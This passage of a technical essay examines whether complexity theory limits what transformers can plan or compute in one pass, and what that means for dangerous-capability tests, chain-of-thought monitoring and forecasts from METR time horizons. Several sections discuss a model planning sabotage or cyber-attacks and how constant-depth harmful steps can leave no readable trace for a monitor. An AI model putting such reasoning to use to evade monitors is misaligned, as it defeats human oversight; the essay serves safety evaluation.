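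$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big],$$

where $V_0$ is zero. A computer can calculate $V_t$ for all states in parallel, but it needs $V_{t-1}$ first. By this method, a plan for 1,000 steps takes 1,000 rounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues base their argument about planning in one pass on a theorem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987, which says that finding the best plan is complete for P. The problem is this hard because a circuit of AND and OR gates can be turned into a planning problem, with each gate as a state. At an OR gate, the planner chooses which of the gate's two inputs to move to. At an AND gate, the move is random, with equal probability for each input. The walk ends at an input bit, and the reward is 1 if that bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The circuit outputs 1 exactly when the planner can guarantee a reward of 1, which means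 the best expected reward is 1. Computing the best expected reward exactly is therefore enough to evaluate the circuit, and evaluating such circuits is complete for P.

This hardness can disappear if a near-optimal plan is enough. Suppose the walk has to pass through 30 AND gates in a row before it reaches the circuit's only 0, and any other turn leads to a 1. The circuit outputs 0, but the planner still gets the reward with probability $1 - 2^{-30}$, missing it about once in a billion runs. A planner that only has to get 99% of the best expected reward doesn't need to compute the circuit's output.

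Approximation also helps when later rewards count for less. If a reward loses 1% of its value for every step of delay, a planner can ignore everything after 459 steps and give up less than 1% of the largest total the rewards could allow. It needs only 459 rounds, however many states there are. Because this number is fixed and TC0 circuits can do the sums, products and comparisons in each round, near-optimal planning of this kind is in TC0. A network with 60 layers could not run the 459 rounds one after another, but no theorem rules out a shorter method.

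Planning is also easier when the outcome of every action is certain. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that parallel algorithms can then quickly find even the best plan, much as a looped transformer finds paths by joining shorter ones.

However, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that approximation does not always help. They construct decision processes in which even an approximately optimal policy requires long serial computation. In a simple illustrative game, a player sees a circuit and wins a point for naming its output. To do well on every circuit, a policy has to evaluate each one, and an almost correct answer earns nothing.

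A model planning sabotage only needs a plan that works, which may be far easier to find than the best plan. It would also see the result of each action before choosing the next, so it might need to plan only a few steps ahead. If it can run code, it can use ordinary software to solve any decision process whose states fit in a table of manageable size. So while the theorem is good evidence about exact planning in one pass, it gives little reason to think that a model with tools cannot plan something harmful.

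### Parallel and serial tasks

The serial scaling hypothesis is that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and decision making, requires more sequential computation, and that more parallel computation is not enough. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in NC, the class that padded looped transformers can reach, and inherently serial otherwise. They assume that P contains some inherently serial problems.

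By this definition, the five-object problem is parallel, even though it is probably too hard for a single forward pass. For testing language models, it is more useful to divide tasks into three groups:

| Depth needed | Example from computer security | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | searching code for a known pattern | more copies of the model in parallel |
| About $\log n$ | finding a route between two machines in a network | a few loops, or a chain of thought |
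| Probably grows with the number of steps | working out what a program will have in memory after a long run | a long chain of thought, or running the program |

Liu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a problem is probably serial if each step clearly depends on earlier ones and skipping steps looks difficult. The rule can mislead, since parity and the five-object problem both look serial even though their steps can be merged. They also classify mathematical question answering as serial, citing GSM8K, although its problems are short. They acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice, or give a sufficiently accurate answer.

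The classification still matters for safety. A harmful task with constant depth may leave little trace in a chain of thought, so an empty chain is weak evidence of safety. An attacker with many chips can also finish such a task quickly, but extra chips do not shorten a serial task in the same way. A calculation that needs a million tokens in sequence, at a hundredth of a second each, takes almost three hours however much hardware the attacker has. Attacks on live systems are often serial because the attacker must wait for the target to respond. Those responses usually reach the model as text, which a monitor can also read.

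If a task is serial, longer reasoning should help more than taking a vote among many short attempts. Liu and colleagues cite experiments on four mathematics benchmarks in which one long chain beat majority voting with the same number of tokens. On difficult science questions, voting stopped helping while longer chains continued to help. Depth also helped outside language models. In a simulated humanoid control task, a network with eight layers of width 256 did better than one with four layers of width 4,096, even though the wider network had roughly a hundred times as many weights. These results support the practical advice, but they do not establish that any of the tasks is formally serial.

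### Token budgets and test conditions

The known lower bounds on chain-of-thought length assume hard attention and ignore constant factors, so they cannot directly give a token count for a real model. They can suggest how a measured count grows on larger problems. For finding a path through a network with $V$ machines and $E$ connections, the bound grows like $E \log V$. Going from 100 machines and 1,000 connections to 1,000 machines and 10,000 connections multiplies this by 15. If a model uses 5,000 tokens on the smaller network, this scaling suggests it will need about 75,000 on the larger one. If testers limit it to 20,000 tokens, it could fail because of the limit alone, and they would mistake this for inability.

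A model with access to a programming language can avoid this overhead by writing a few lines of code. An inability argument must hold in every realistic setting, so testers should allow tools, long reasoning and repeated attempts. A model that fails at a task in one pass may succeed easily with them. Tests without written reasoning serve a different purpose, which is to find the harmful steps a model could take without leaving a readable trace.

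Testers can learn more by varying the length of the task. If accuracy without written reasoning falls as the task gets longer, and recovers when the model is allowed to write out its reasoning, the model probably needs the serial steps that writing provides. If accuracy stays high at lengths that should require more serial steps than the network's layers can perform, the model may have found a shortcut, or its design may contain recurrence that the testers don't know about.

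Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions of a dangerous task to measure a margin of safety. For a cyber-attack, the margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can do and an autonomous attack on real systems. Based on the theory, one way to make the versions progressively harder is to add steps that depend on earlier ones. Adding independent items would mostly measure reliability, since a model can handle them in parallel.

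### Designs that train in parallel

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal attribute their TC0 limit on transformers to the design choice of processing all positions in parallel. Parallel computation makes very large training runs practical, so they expect any future architecture trained at that scale to have similar limits.

This argument is about training efficiency and doesn't prove a limit on all future designs. It explains why developers have been slow to return to fully recurrent networks, whose updates cannot run in parallel during training. But a design whose updates can be merged in pairs, like DeltaNet's, can train efficiently without being limited to constant depth. Such a design could in principle solve the five-object problem, so developers have considerable room to add serial power despite the tradeoff.

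The forecast also covers only the processing of existing text. In reinforcement learning, developers train reasoning models on chains that the models write one token at a time, so they already accept the drawbacks of serial computation. Reasoning in vectors during this stage instead need not increase the number of sequential passes. The drawbacks of serial training are therefore a weak guarantee that future models will keep reasoning in text.

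Some designs can do less serial computation than they appear to. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model whose network lies in TC0 can solve only problems in TC0, even if it revises its output infinitely many times. For a well-trained model, the error falls in proportion to $d/T$, where $T$ is the number of revisions and $d$ measures the complexity of the output. If that complexity is fixed, a constant number of revisions is therefore almost as good as infinitely many. The theorem does not apply if developers train the network for a different objective, or if the output's complexity grows with the problem, as it may when the model writes out its working.

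Liu and colleagues suggest that future models may need recurrent structures, although these can be harder to train. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want models with "high serial depth, but low *opaque* serial depth", which readable chains of thought provide. The theorems are compatible with both goals, so the choice between text and hidden recurrence depends on what developers value and what works in training.

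### Forecasts from measured trends

The main alternative to a theorem is to extend a measured trend. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and models can use tools. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is therefore close to a serial one, but this depends on how people divide up work and does not establish what the fastest possible method is.

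From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Depth in open models takes three and a half years to double, and in that time the horizon would grow 64-fold at this rate. Most of that growth has to come from something other than deeper networks, such as better training, longer reasoning or better use of tools. The theorems give no reason to expect the trend to stop at any particular length.

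Trend forecasts have also been wrong, sometimes in the opposite direction from forecasts based on theorems. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The longest horizon measured at that point was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra thought the January forecast was much too low.

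METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used up to that point. When METR (2026) introduced that set, only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. The choice of curve also matters, since reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100% (METR, 2026).

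The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their absolute values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tested, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of human time also do not mean equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

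*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest evaluations, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When models designed new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Expressivity theory does not predict this gap between judgment and coding, because the difficulty seems to be knowing what a good answer is and training for it.

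Extrapolated horizons may also greatly exceed what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap could come from the tasks, since METR's have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much internal work lacks. A cyber-attack with a clear test of success may resemble METR's tasks more than it resembles office work.

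A trend can at least give a dated margin of safety, which no expressivity theorem can. Suppose an attack takes experts 100 hours and a model's horizon is 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches 100 hours in about 21 months. If the starting horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, that date moves by more than eight months in either direction. The model could also become dangerous well before its horizon reaches 100 hours, because an attacker who can try many times does not need a 50% chance of success on each attempt.
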